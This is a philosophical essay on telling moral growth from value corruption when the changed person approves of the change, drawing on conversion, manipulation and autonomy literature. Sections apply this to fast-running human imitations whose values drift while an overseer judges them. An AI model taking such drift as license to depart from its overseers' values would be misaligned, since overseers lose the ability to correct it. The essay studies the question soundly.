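# Telling moral growth from value corruption when the changed person approves of the change

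## Judging a change of values that the changed person approves

People's values change over a lifetime, mostly gradually but sometimes fast, as when a man finds God in middle age or a student joins an extremist movement within months of leaving home. Afterwards the person often approves of the change and would not want the old outlook back, though friends and family may see it differently. The question is how to tell whether such a change was moral growth, meaning a change for the better, or value corruption, meaning a change for the worse or one that deserves no deference because of how it arose.

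Philosophers have long discussed this question about human beings. It has also come up in artificial intelligence research, where some people propose building computer systems that think and act as a particular person would. Such a system could also change its values and approve of the change.

### What counts as a change of values

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is worth wanting or doing. Passing desires and factual beliefs are not values, but a change in them can look like a change in values from outside. In *Premise One*, an essay on how human values change, Ammann (2023) gives the example of someone who likes chocolate, believes there is some in a yellow box, and so wants the box. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it, but they still like chocolate. A rough test is to refill the box and see whether the interest comes back. A similar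 test for moods is to see whether the change fades with sleep or time, since a man who snaps at everyone for a week after a funeral has not acquired a harsh value. Ammann also excludes "pretend" change, where a person acts against their values because somebody is pointing a gun at them.

A sceptic could treat every change of values like the yellow box. On this view, when Garry learns to love poetry, he has only found a new way to get pleasure, which he valued all along. Ammann replies that anyone can posit a deeper, fixed value behind any change, so positing one doesn't help predict whether Garry will take to jazz next. That seems right, but the line between belief and value is still hard to find in practice, as the first of Ammann's three kinds of value change shows.

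That kind is replacement, in which a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Anna used to eat meat, then changed her mind about the moral standing of animals and became a vegetarian. (If she only learned that pigs feel more than she had thought, this looks like the yellow box again.) In value development, a person adds a value and keeps the old ones. Bob, who prizes courage, comes to prize compassion as well. In refinement, a person works out a more detailed version of a value they already hold. Clara thought honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think it also ruled out deceiving people by other means.

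Ammann counts any of these as a real change only if it shows in how the person reasons and behaves, and if it could have gone another way. Clara might have decided instead that white lies are harmless. If her path had been inevitable, it would be better to say that a value she already held had merely unfolded.

Calling a change of values a refinement, an addition or a replacement doesn't settle whether it was for the better. A person can refine their idea of cruelty until it no longer covers anything done to foreigners, even though refinement sounds like the safest of the three. A newly added loyalty to a leader can override all of a person's other values without formally replacing any of them.

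### Conversion, radicalization and big decisions

An abrupt value change is a change in a person's basic values that is fast relative to their life and more than a small adjustment. Religious conversion is the classic example. In the New Testament, Saul becomes the Apostle Paul after his experience on the road to Damascus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that this changed his whole way of living as well as his beliefs. *Big Decisions*, by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), includes non-religious conversions, such as those into and out of communism, and cites William James on conversions set off by ambition, revenge or patriotic devotion. Radicalization, in which a person comes to embrace an extreme political or religious cause and sometimes violence on its behalf, also counts when it happens quickly.

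Ullmann-Margalit was interested in the limits of decision theory, the formal study of how to choose the option that best serves what one wants, given what one believes. Oxford University Press's *Transformative Choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) uses grocery shopping to explain her distinction between small, medium and big decisions. Writing the week's shopping list is a medium decision, and weighing pros and cons works well for it. Picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision, with nothing to weigh. A big decision may change the mindset with which a person would have written the list.

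Her earlier version of the essay, *Opting* (1984–85), gives big decisions four marks:

- The decision is likely to transform the core of the person's beliefs and desires.
- It allows no way back, or only one at prohibitive cost.
- The person knows both of these things while deciding.
- The rejected option stays with them afterwards, as a possible yardstick for the life they chose.

She calls this *opting*, and contrasts it with *drifting* and *converting*. People who drift make a series of small decisions and see only in retrospect that together these shaped their lives. She mentions a study that found many criminal careers began this way. People who convert know that their life is about to change but feel they have no choice. They also look back on their previous life as wrong or wicked.

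Both features of conversion should make a listener careful, because "there was no other way" and "my old life was wicked" describe how things look to someone who already holds the new values. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people who find such a large open choice too hard to face may subtly arrange for one option to look inevitable. If she is right, the feeling of compulsion is poor evidence of what caused the change.

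The term *transformative experience* comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) defines it as an experience that changes a person in two connected ways. It is epistemically transformative because it teaches them what something is like, which they could not have known without going through it, and personally transformative because it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Her main real-life example is having a first child, and her imaginary one is an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires you meet recommend it, including a friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting and now assures you that you'll be very happy. Paul asks how much you should trust them, given that the bite may have distorted their desires.

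Critics have mostly challenged Paul on whether people can know enough beforehand to choose rationally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a positive experience, though none of them can describe it, and so, they argue, it is rational to look. This is a good answer about choosing under ignorance, but it relies on the assumption that "positive" means the same thing before and after looking. The vampires also all report that their change was positive, but the change may have altered what they count as positive.

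### Why approval is weak evidence

The central difficulty is that an abrupt change of values also changes the standard by which the person judges the change. Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons their "rationality base", and says that opting exchanges one base for another. She contrasts this with ordinary learning, in which a person's new opinions can in principle be calculated from the old ones plus the new evidence, and the structure of the old opinions survives. A big decision alters too many judgments at once for such a calculation, and it also alters how the person sorts experience and decides what to notice. She compares it to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. The person could not have worked out the result in advance, and afterwards judges it from the new base.

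A footnote to *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. The man before the change (Old Person) did not want the preferences that the man after it (New Person) had and approved of having. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with further questions: "Who is asking?" and "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

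Approval may still count for something, but how much depends on how often each kind of change ends in approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people who have grown approve of their new values, and that 90% of people whose values have been corrupted do too. Learning that someone approves then multiplies the odds that they have grown rather than been corrupted by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. Learning that someone disapproves halves those odds (5/10). With numbers like these, a changed person's disapproval would give an outsider much stronger evidence than their approval.

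In an online discussion of computer copies of people, *A World of Competing Human Emulations…*, one participant remarked that we usually endorse the way our values change. Another guessed that this is about 70% tautology, because we value what we now value, 20% after-the-fact justification of our own decisions, and only 10% real agreement between the earlier and later selves. The percentages are only a guess, but they illustrate the worry that a person's approval of their new values may be weak evidence that the change was good.

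Someone judging such a change can make two mistakes. They can accept corrupted values because the person who holds them is sincere and content, or they can mistake an improvement for damage and suppress it. For example, many slave traders would have thought a colleague unwell if he came to loathe the trade. Ammann's overview, *The Value Change Problem*, similarly requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones.

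No blanket policy avoids both errors. Accepting every change that the changed person endorses will eventually let corruption stand, and reversing every large change will eventually undo growth. Sorting changes by the type of experience that caused them doesn't help much either. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes, war leaves some people significantly kinder and others significantly more callous.

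### Human imitations and their overseers

A human imitation is a computer system that reproduces how a particular person, or people in general, would think and act. One of the two main ways to make one is to train it on human behaviour. Large language models already do something like this, since they learn to continue text that people wrote. The other is to emulate a brain by simulating its activity in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the person would. Brain emulation is a long way off, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

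Imitating humans is attractive for AI safety because an imitation of a decent person should be decent. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says that simulations derived from humans should have motivations and values similar to ours, and that we should be able to reason about them as we do about each other. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody. This argument is strong on extinction but less reassuring about lesser harms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that humans are not always benign or trustworthy, which matters more when the system copying them can act at great scale and speed.

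Speed also makes value change pressing. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal*, imagines simulated people whom one could copy like any other software and run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a biological human. There would be strong reasons to do so. *Does davidad's Uploading Moonshot Work?*, a dialogue about using emulated researchers to make AI safe, describes the idea as running the researchers faster instead of making them more productive. They would live through about 38 years in two weeks at a thousand times normal speed, or 27 years in a day at ten thousand times. An imitation could start on Monday with the values of the person it copies and by Tuesday have lived through more than most careers, possibly alone. *Alignment as Uploading with More Steps*, which defends building AI out of emulated people, concedes that running an emulation 10,000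 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane" would break its agreement with the original person. Its author thinks competent schemes would avoid this. Because people would notice insanity, it is an easier case than a sane, articulate imitation with different values.

Somebody then has to decide whether to go on relying on it. That person or body is the overseer. Comparing the imitation with its original won't settle the matter, because the original, after 38 years of the same life, might have changed as well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a related point about people: it is unclear what aligning a system with a person even means once that person's preferences change. (Formal models of changing preferences run into the same trouble.)

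Unlike a convert's family, an overseer has a saved state, a stored copy of the imitation at one moment that can be started again later. But Karnofsky warns that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over them, so the overseer judging a change may well have set the working conditions that caused it.

### Four criteria and three invented cases

There are four competing criteria for telling growth from corruption. A change is growth under *reflective endorsement* if the changed person still approves of the new values after thinking carefully about them. It deserves acceptance under *process legitimacy* if it came about in an acceptable way, such as one the person could steer or stop, whatever the resulting values. It is growth under *continuity* if the earlier self could recognise the new values as an acceptable development of its own commitments.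 It is growth under *outside judgment* if people who did not undergo the change judge it to be for the better, often after seeing its effects.

In ordinary life the four often agree, so it is hard to see what each contributes. The three invented cases below are meant to separate them. In each, the imitation copies a particular person, the overseer holds a saved state from just before the change began, and the imitation calmly endorses its new values and does not want to go back.

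*Case 1.* A retired judge gave generously to famine relief. An imitation of the judge spends twenty subjective years reading and arguing about ethics, with plenty of rest and able opponents. It concludes, through slow and careful reasoning, that the suffering of strangers does not matter. It can explain every step and answer each objection it has met. It is still kind to the people it knows.

*Case 2.* An imitation of a rather tight-fisted clerk checks the same kind of form over and over for what it experiences as thirty years. It has no company, and the work exhausts it. It ends up wanting to give nearly everything it has to people it will never meet, and it thinks of its old self as mean.

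*Case 3.* An imitation of an engineer devoted to her profession and family has an overwhelming experience in a virtual environment that lasts less than an hour. Afterwards the imitation no longer cares about the profession or the family, and it puts reverence for all living things above everything else. It still reasons about other matters as well as before. When the overseer asks why its values changed, it cannot give a reason and says only that it has seen what matters.

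## Reflective endorsement by the changed person

The imitations of the judge, the clerk and the engineer all approve of their new values. Under reflective endorsement, that approval decides whether the change was growth or corruption, as long as it survives careful thought. There are two good arguments for deferring to approval, even though it looked like weak evidence above.

One question is who has the authority to judge the change. Suppose a woman of fifty leaves her law firm to join a convent, and her brother thinks she has lost her mind. If she thinks it over for a year and still wants to stay, most people would say the decision is hers. Her brother is judging by his own values, which were shaped by outside influences too, including his parents, his school and thirty years in insurance. It isn't obvious why those values should govern her life.

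This is a strong argument for leaving her alone, but a weaker one for saying that she has grown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that someone can run her own life and still be unable to tell right from wrong. The argument also doesn't establish how far others should rely on her; her brother, for example, can respect her vows and still not want her to manage his pension.

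The other argument is that nobody is better placed to judge than the person who changed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, then that option is better for them. The nun has been both a lawyer and a nun, and her brother has been neither. If L. A. Paul is right that some experiences teach what nobody could know beforehand, the brother can't get the same knowledge by reading about convents.

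But Mill's test leaves morality out. The judge's imitation claims that the suffering of strangers doesn't matter, not that indifference to famine is good for *it*, and having held both views gives it no obvious expertise on whether that suffering matters. The "fully acquainted" condition is also a problem. Sobel has argued that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody. Similarly, the nun now remembers the law firm from a nun's point of view.

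### Frankfurt on identifying with a desire

So far "approval" has been a loose word. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it a more exact meaning in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His account uses three notions, which Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, sets out briefly:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
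- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that actually moves you to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. A "wanton" addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. On Frankfurt's account, people identify with a desire when they want it to be the one that moves them, and their will is free when they can have the will they want.

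This helps with some changes of values. A man who longs for the meetings of a sect has endorsed the change if he is glad of the longing, but not if he wishes he didn't have it, even if he keeps attending. But Frankfurt also allows for a *willing* addict, who is delighted with his craving. An outsider may wonder how much of that delight the drug causes.

Appealing to second-order desires also leads to a regress. A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view, and adding a third-order desire to approve it raises the same question again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction stops the regress because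 an absence of unrest needs no further desire to approve it. But it also makes endorsement easier to achieve, since exhaustion can remove restlessness just as conviction can.

Other philosophers have looked for a more reliable attitude than the one Frankfurt relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with Gary Watson, who appeals to the person's judgment of what is valuable, and Michael Bratman, who appeals to the person's policies. Neither approach helps much with an abrupt change, because a convert has new judgments and policies too.

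*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls theories like Frankfurt's and Bratman's "structural" and distinguishes them from "procedural" ones, such as Gerald Dworkin's and John Christman's. A structural theory looks at how a person's attitudes fit together now. When a change replaces most of those attitudes at once, the fit may be perfect by the following morning. (Alfred Mele's cases of secretly implanted values exploit exactly this.)

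### What the person would approve with full information

The usual repair is to count only the approval a person would give if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls all defended accounts of a person's good along these lines. Joe Carlsmith calls the general view *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would favour it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the facts or removing inconsistencies. So the idealized approval makes the thing valuable for that person, and there is no independent truth about its value.

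One of Carlsmith's examples fits radicalization well. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. An idealizer can therefore say that she is making a mistake by her own standards, whereas a test of plain endorsement would miss the mistake because her actual approval is sincere.

David Enoch has argued that subjectivists aren't entitled to this repair. He says it makes sense to charge a watch's battery before checking the time because the watch might be wrong. If its reading determined the time, there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for them, it's unclear why the desires should be corrected first. Enoch suspects that idealizers either believe in an independent truth after all or are adjusting the theory until it gives answers they like.

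Sobel replies that the correction has a different purpose. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it is. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Giving her accurate information, including a sense of what the marriage would feel like, makes her desire more truly a desire for the marriage she would actually have. Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers can cleanse the palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time and vary the order without any idea of which flavour ought to win.

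This seems a good answer to Enoch, and an overseer can apply it by checking whether the changed person accurately understands what they now approve of and what they gave up. A recruit who believes that his movement mostly runs soup kitchens would fail this check. But ice cream is an easy case, because the taster's palate stays the same from one spoonful to the next. A conversion can change the standards by which a person judges both lives. The convert may then have every fact right about both and prefer the new one because their standards changed.

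### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith used to treat idealizing subjectivism as his best guess about value, and he criticizes it as someone who would have liked it to work. The basic difficulty is choosing the idealization procedure. A blow to the head and a long course of reading can both change what a person values, so there has to be some basis for counting the reading as an idealization and the blow as an injury.

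Letting the person's idealized self choose the idealization procedure is circular, since nobody can identify that self until they have picked a procedure. Some procedures do approve of themselves, in that whoever goes through them is glad to have done so, but this test is far too easy to pass, which is the same problem the convert raises. Carlsmith observes that if he could brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also get them to regard the brainwashing as seeing the light.

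If the person's *actual* attitudes determine the procedure instead, the circularity disappears, but those attitudes are then beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that locks in their present beliefs and shuts out further evidence. A theorist can try to avoid both problems by prescribing a procedure for everyone, but then the theorist's own values influence choices such as whether to consult people when they are calm or agitated, and whether to add empathy.

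A commenter on Carlsmith's argument suggested changing in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. A person might trust a version of themselves who is merely better rested and out of danger to choose the next improvement. Carlsmith agreed that this was a useful rule of thumb. The commenter conceded that it quickly becomes less useful once the obvious problems are fixed, and that even simple steps involve value judgments. It also helps little with abrupt changes, such as the engineer's imitation going from one set of values to another in under an hour, because there may have been no small steps to approve.

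Indeterminacy is the worry that different reasonable procedures for reflection produce different values. Suppose a novel free of falsehoods and logical errors regularly turned altruists into egoists. Should a fully informed person have read it? An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it but would call it insight afterwards. The order of books and experiences could also matter, so that two equally well-informed versions of the same person end up with opposed values. More facts may not help, because on the subjectivist's own view, facts about the world don't determine what anyone should want for its own sake.

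The versions might converge, though nobody has shown that they would. A better reply, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is to accept some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Similarly, if nearly every plausible idealized version of a person would reject torturing cats, then torturing cats is a mistake for that person, even if the versions disagree about other things. This reply works well for extreme corruption but less well for the clerk, because idealized versions of a tight-fisted man might well disagree about how much to give away.

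Passivity is the least familiar of the three objections. An idealizer who wants to know what to value asks what an ideal self would value. But the ideal self, who has all the facts, faces the same question, and it can never get started if its answer is "whatever I would choose with all the facts". At some point somebody has to choose without consulting a further self. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, and replies that the friend is free to reject that self. On this view, idealized selves are advisers, and people partly create their values by deciding which advice to take.

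The idea that a convert's choice to stand by their new values helps create the standard for judging them is attractive as guidance for someone making up their own mind, but it gives little help to anyone judging from outside. If the convert's choice helps create the standard, so does the old self's choice to refuse those values, and an outsider has no way to rank the two. An adviser's approval can still be evidence of growth, but only if growth consists in something other than that approval.

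### Do people's usual feelings about their own drift count?

In the 2025 discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a commenter said that their values had changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy of them would soon diverge. The poster replied that people usually endorse such changes, and added that they felt protective and affectionate towards their own self of ten or fifteen years ago. The commenter then offered the sceptical guess described earlier, and said they could also imagine being horrified by a version of themselves that had drifted for hundreds of years.

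Somebody else joked in reply, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." But this is the current self's account of what the past self would say, given without the past self's input.

The commenter then bet that, at four or five, the author would have wanted the money they have now spent on candy and toys. The author remembered wanting to play with swords, and still wants to. The author also suggested that children may not be complete agents, and that minds are much more stable once they mature. The commenter agreed that adult minds are more stable, but thought that preferences still shift over decades and that people are usually bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

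No one in the exchange had data. The sceptic still seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow point, since people who simply like whatever they currently value would approve of bad drift too. The earlier self's opinion of the later one would be better evidence, but in ordinary life nobody can go back and ask for it. The author's point about maturity does make the problem less serious for stable adults, because small changes are less worrying, but it gives little reassurance about an imitation that lives through 38 years in a fortnight.

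### When to ask

A person's approval also depends on the date. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this into a formal rule for AI systems that influence what people want. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes over time, written θ(t) at time t. A trajectory, τ, is the whole history of the person, their surroundings and the system's actions up to a final time T. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

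D(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with that history, judged by the preferences they have at the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. D is high if the person would, looking back, prefer some readily available revision of what happened.

The change is judged from the end because people often regret what they enjoyed at the time and are glad of things that were hard. But the result depends on T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge by calling the rule "horizon-relative". Suppose a student joins an extremist movement and ε is set at 0.3 (the numbers are invented). After six months the student is thrilled and D is 0.1, so the recruitment passes. After three years the student has left in disgust and D is 0.7, so the same recruitment fails.

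Kanwal and Tran mention two alternatives: requiring endorsement over a whole window of time, or adding up later regret with a discount. Either could catch the student who leaves, but not the one who stays for life and never regrets it. At the other extreme, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests running an emulation of oneself for only twenty seconds to get early warning of reasoning steps one would soon regret. That might work for slips in a proof, but few people would regret a conversion that quickly. Whoever sets T has a good deal of influence over the answer, and with an imitation that would usually be the overseer.

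A system could satisfy the rule more directly by changing θ(T) until the person approves, so Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. A separate constraint, *bounded influence*, limits how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. The limit applies both to the total difference and to the difference at any one step. This is a sensible guard against manipulation, but the per-step cap would also stop a system from prompting a sudden change for the better. Under a further constraint, the system must not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate, which fits Sobel's reason for wanting informed approval.

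### How much a tougher test would help

Suppose, then, that approval is evidence that a change is growth but doesn't make it growth. If it did, everyone who approved would have grown by definition, and there would be nothing to calculate. Imagine 1,000 people whose values changed abruptly, 700 of them for the better, so the chance that any one of them has grown is 0.70 before we ask whether they approve. As in the earlier illustration, 95% of those who grew approve of the change, and so do 90% of those whose values were corrupted.

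Then 665 of the people who grew and 270 of those who were corrupted approve of their change. Someone who approves has a 665/935 chance of having grown, or about 0.71, so the overseer has learned almost nothing by asking.

In a harder test, independent critics put the best objections they can find to each person, and only those who still approve of their change pass. If 80% of the 700 people who have grown pass and only 30% of the 300 corrupted ones do, that makes 560 and 90 passes. The chance that someone who passes has grown then rises to 560/650, or about 0.86.

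| Test | Pass, of 700 who grew | Pass, of 300 corrupted | Chance of growth after a pass | Chance of growth after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves when asked | 665 | 270 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Still approves after the critics' best objections | 560 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

These numbers are all made up, and the improvement comes almost entirely from the fall from 90% to 30%. The main justification for that fall would be that corrupted approval rests on false beliefs or unexamined questions that critics can expose. A recruit may approve of his movement because he thinks it has never hurt anyone, or because he has never had to say what happens to the people it expels. The test works if his approval ends when the false belief is corrected. It may fail if he has come to care less about the people who get hurt, because there may be no false belief to correct.

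The critics would also have to be independent of whoever caused the change, and have objections that the person hasn't already rehearsed answers to. Movements that expect hostile relatives can prepare recruits to answer the relatives' objections.

Fluency is a bigger problem, because some people can defend almost anything. If 70% of the corrupted people were that good at arguing, the chance of growth after a pass would fall to 560/770, or about 0.73, which is hardly better than just asking. People who have grown may also fail the test unfairly, because a person can become kinder without being able to explain why kindness is right. That is one reason to expect more of them to fail than the 5% who disapprove when simply asked.

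Finally, somebody would have to measure these rates by collecting past cases, sorting them into growth and corruption, and counting how many in each group passed the endorsement test. The sorting can't rely on endorsement, because that would make the measurement circular. So an overseer who uses endorsement as evidence needs at least one other criterion, even if only to find out how good the evidence is.

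### Verdicts on the three cases

*Case 1, the judge.* Under reflective endorsement, this counts as growth. The imitation has thought for twenty subjective years, against able opponents, and can answer every objection it has met. An idealizer could still ask that it first meet a starving child, because Sidgwick wanted a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual", and reading about famine is not the same. If the imitation did so, vividly and at length, and remained unmoved, the criterion would offer no further grounds for refusing to call the change growth. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the criterion. An overseer who treats approval only as evidence should also give the imitation's success against critics less weight than most people's, because it is a copy of a judge with two decades of extra practice at arguing.

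*Case 2, the clerk.* It is too early to tell whether this change is growth or corruption. The imitation is calm, sincere and satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but it is exhausted and has had nobody to talk to for thirty subjective years, so its approval doesn't come from careful thought. The overseer should let it rest, give it company and good objections, and ask again. If it still wants to give nearly everything away, the change is growth, however miserably it came about.

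*Case 3, the engineer.* The versions of the criterion disagree about this case. Frankfurt asks for no reasons, and the imitation shows no restlessness or resistance, so on his account the reverence for living things is its own. Sobel would want to know whether the imitation has an accurate picture of the profession and family it has given up, and of what a life of reverence would be like. The overseer could check this. The critics require approval to survive an objection. The imitation may well pass if it only has to listen and still approve, but it fails if it has to give an answer, since all it can say is that it has seen what matters.

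## Legitimacy of the process that caused the change

Besides asking whether the changed person approves, an overseer can look at how the change came about. Suppose two sisters have both given up meat. One spent a summer working in an abattoir and then a year reading about what animals feel. The other has a boyfriend who kept her short of sleep, drove away her friends and shouted at her until she agreed with him. The sisters hold the same value with equal conviction, and both say they are glad they changed. Most people, whatever they think about meat, would wish someone had stepped in to help the second sister.

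On the process legitimacy view, whether other people should accept the change depends on whether a legitimate process caused it. This avoids some of the problems with relying on the changed person's approval, because what happened during a conversion stays the same even if the conversion changes how the person sees their past. People who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong can also agree that sleep deprivation is an illegitimate way to change someone's mind about it.

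How someone came to hold a new value can also be evidence of whether that value is good. The boyfriend's methods would have worked about as well for hunting as for vegetarianism, so their success is no evidence that vegetarianism is right. By contrast, a summer in an abattoir is much more likely to put someone off meat than to make them keener on it.

### Ammann's three jazz lovers

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that value change can be legitimate or illegitimate. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure. Just as a government can win a fair election and then pass foolish laws, a person's values can change through a proper process and still get worse.

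Ammann's main examples are about jazz, so that judging the change doesn't depend on whether the new value is a good one. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. He struggles at first but ends up loving it. Elsa also starts out indifferent to jazz. She joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it, and she ends up loving it too.

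Ammann finds that Daniel's and Elsa's cases differ in self-determination, meaning how far each person brought about the change themselves, and in whether they could slow, stop or redirect the process. Daniel could have gone home at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychology in ways that made it hard for her to control the process.

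Finley's case is harder to judge. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley did not expect the change, a company runs the system for revenue, and watching may have become compulsive. But nobody drugged Finley, who could have closed the app with some effort. Ammann places the case somewhere between the other two, which seems right. Most real influences, such as a first job or new friends, probably belong in the middle as well.

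The criterion is harder to accept when more is at stake. Ammann concedes that it would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone in the world against war, but argues that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. Someone with such a button may well be able to change people's values in other ways too.

### Values installed overnight

If approval were enough, it wouldn't matter how people came by their values. Frankfurt accepted this, at least for moral responsibility. When someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

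Stories about manipulation cast doubt on this claim. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), manipulators give a student called Beth the desire to study. She also wants to want to study, so she passes a simple endorsement test, yet she doesn't seem responsible for her new diligence. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, prefers stories in which the person has more to lose. In one, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally nice. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. It is hard to blame her as one would an ordinary killer.

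The argument applies to good values too. In an interview with the Social Trends Institute, Mele describes two fathers who each take out a huge loan to send a daughter to university. George developed his admirable parental values over many years. Manny cared little about his daughter until he woke up this morning, after alien scientists had replaced his values with ones that match George's. Mele thinks George deserves credit for the loan and Manny doesn't, though their states of mind are very similar.

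Mele turns these stories into a rule. A person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- For years, until the manipulation, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators suddenly and radically changed them, without his consent and through no fault of his own.
- The new values either leave him unable to bring himself to act otherwise, or leave him able to do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave him.

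This is a good argument against endorsement as a test of credit and blame, but its implications for growth are less clear. Manny may deserve no credit, but his daughter has a better father today than yesterday. If growth just means a change for the better, he seems to have grown without earning it. Someone who cares about process could reply that relying on Manny is still unwise, since whoever replaced his values last night might do it again tonight.

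Mele's rule excludes people with a certain kind of bad history but doesn't require a good one. He is cautious because of imaginary beings he calls "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of a real person's psychology and live for at most a minute. He doesn't know whether a minuteling would be responsible for its first decision, and he doesn't want to rule that out by definition. A newly started human imitation is similar. It has a lifetime of memories but no actions of its own, so a rule that required a record of past actions would disqualify it.

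### The upbringing nobody chose

A defender of Frankfurt can say that everyone's values have causes they didn't choose, such as their parents, their first language and the century they were born in, so it is arbitrary to object only when the cause is a scientist or a cult. Garnett (2015) puts the challenge in general form, asking why it should matter who or what shaped people if they can be free even though natural forces made them what they are.

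One reply is that manipulation, unlike ordinary upbringing, damages people. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations of why brainwashed people seem unfree. Either they lack ultimate control over what they do, or the manipulation has harmed their psychological capacities. Only the first explanation threatens everyone's freedom, since a decent childhood builds the ability to weigh considerations and resist impulses. The second helps explain Elsa's case but not Manny's, because his capacities are intact.

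Mele has a different reply, about a nice little boy called Mickey who is just old enough to be responsible for what he does. Manipulators give Mickey a little rascal's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, although the philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that how children got their first values can't matter, because which values they start with is "dumb luck". Mele thinks it is unfair because Mickey had already helped a little to shape his old values, the new ones are very different, and he would probably not have been unkind without the manipulators.

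Giving a child their first values is different from overwriting values that somebody already has, and this difference seems enough to answer the charge of arbitrariness. But it doesn't cover the case of a child born into Elsa's cult, who never had any other values to overwrite. For that case, it is better to ask what the child would think, as an adult, on learning how the cult had raised them.

### Whether the person would mind how it happened

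In John Christman's original test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person was autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. In a later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a value *now* if they thought about it in light of its history. To be alienated from a value is to feel it as a constraint and want to be rid of it.

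Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she has suppressed from memory. If she would disown the revolutionary cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. A man who thinks his parents were too strict may still accept how he turned out. He counts as autonomous because he objects to the process but not to the values it gave him. This answers the worry about upbringing well, because it lets people own values they never chose.

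The reflection must also be free of anything that guarantees its result. Christman's examples include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that leaves little room to raise questions. The last example would cover the child born into the cult.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that the test is ambiguous because Christman sometimes refers to alienation and sometimes to *deep* alienation. If only deep alienation counts, the test is too weak, since a person can have serious misgivings about a value without wanting to get rid of it.

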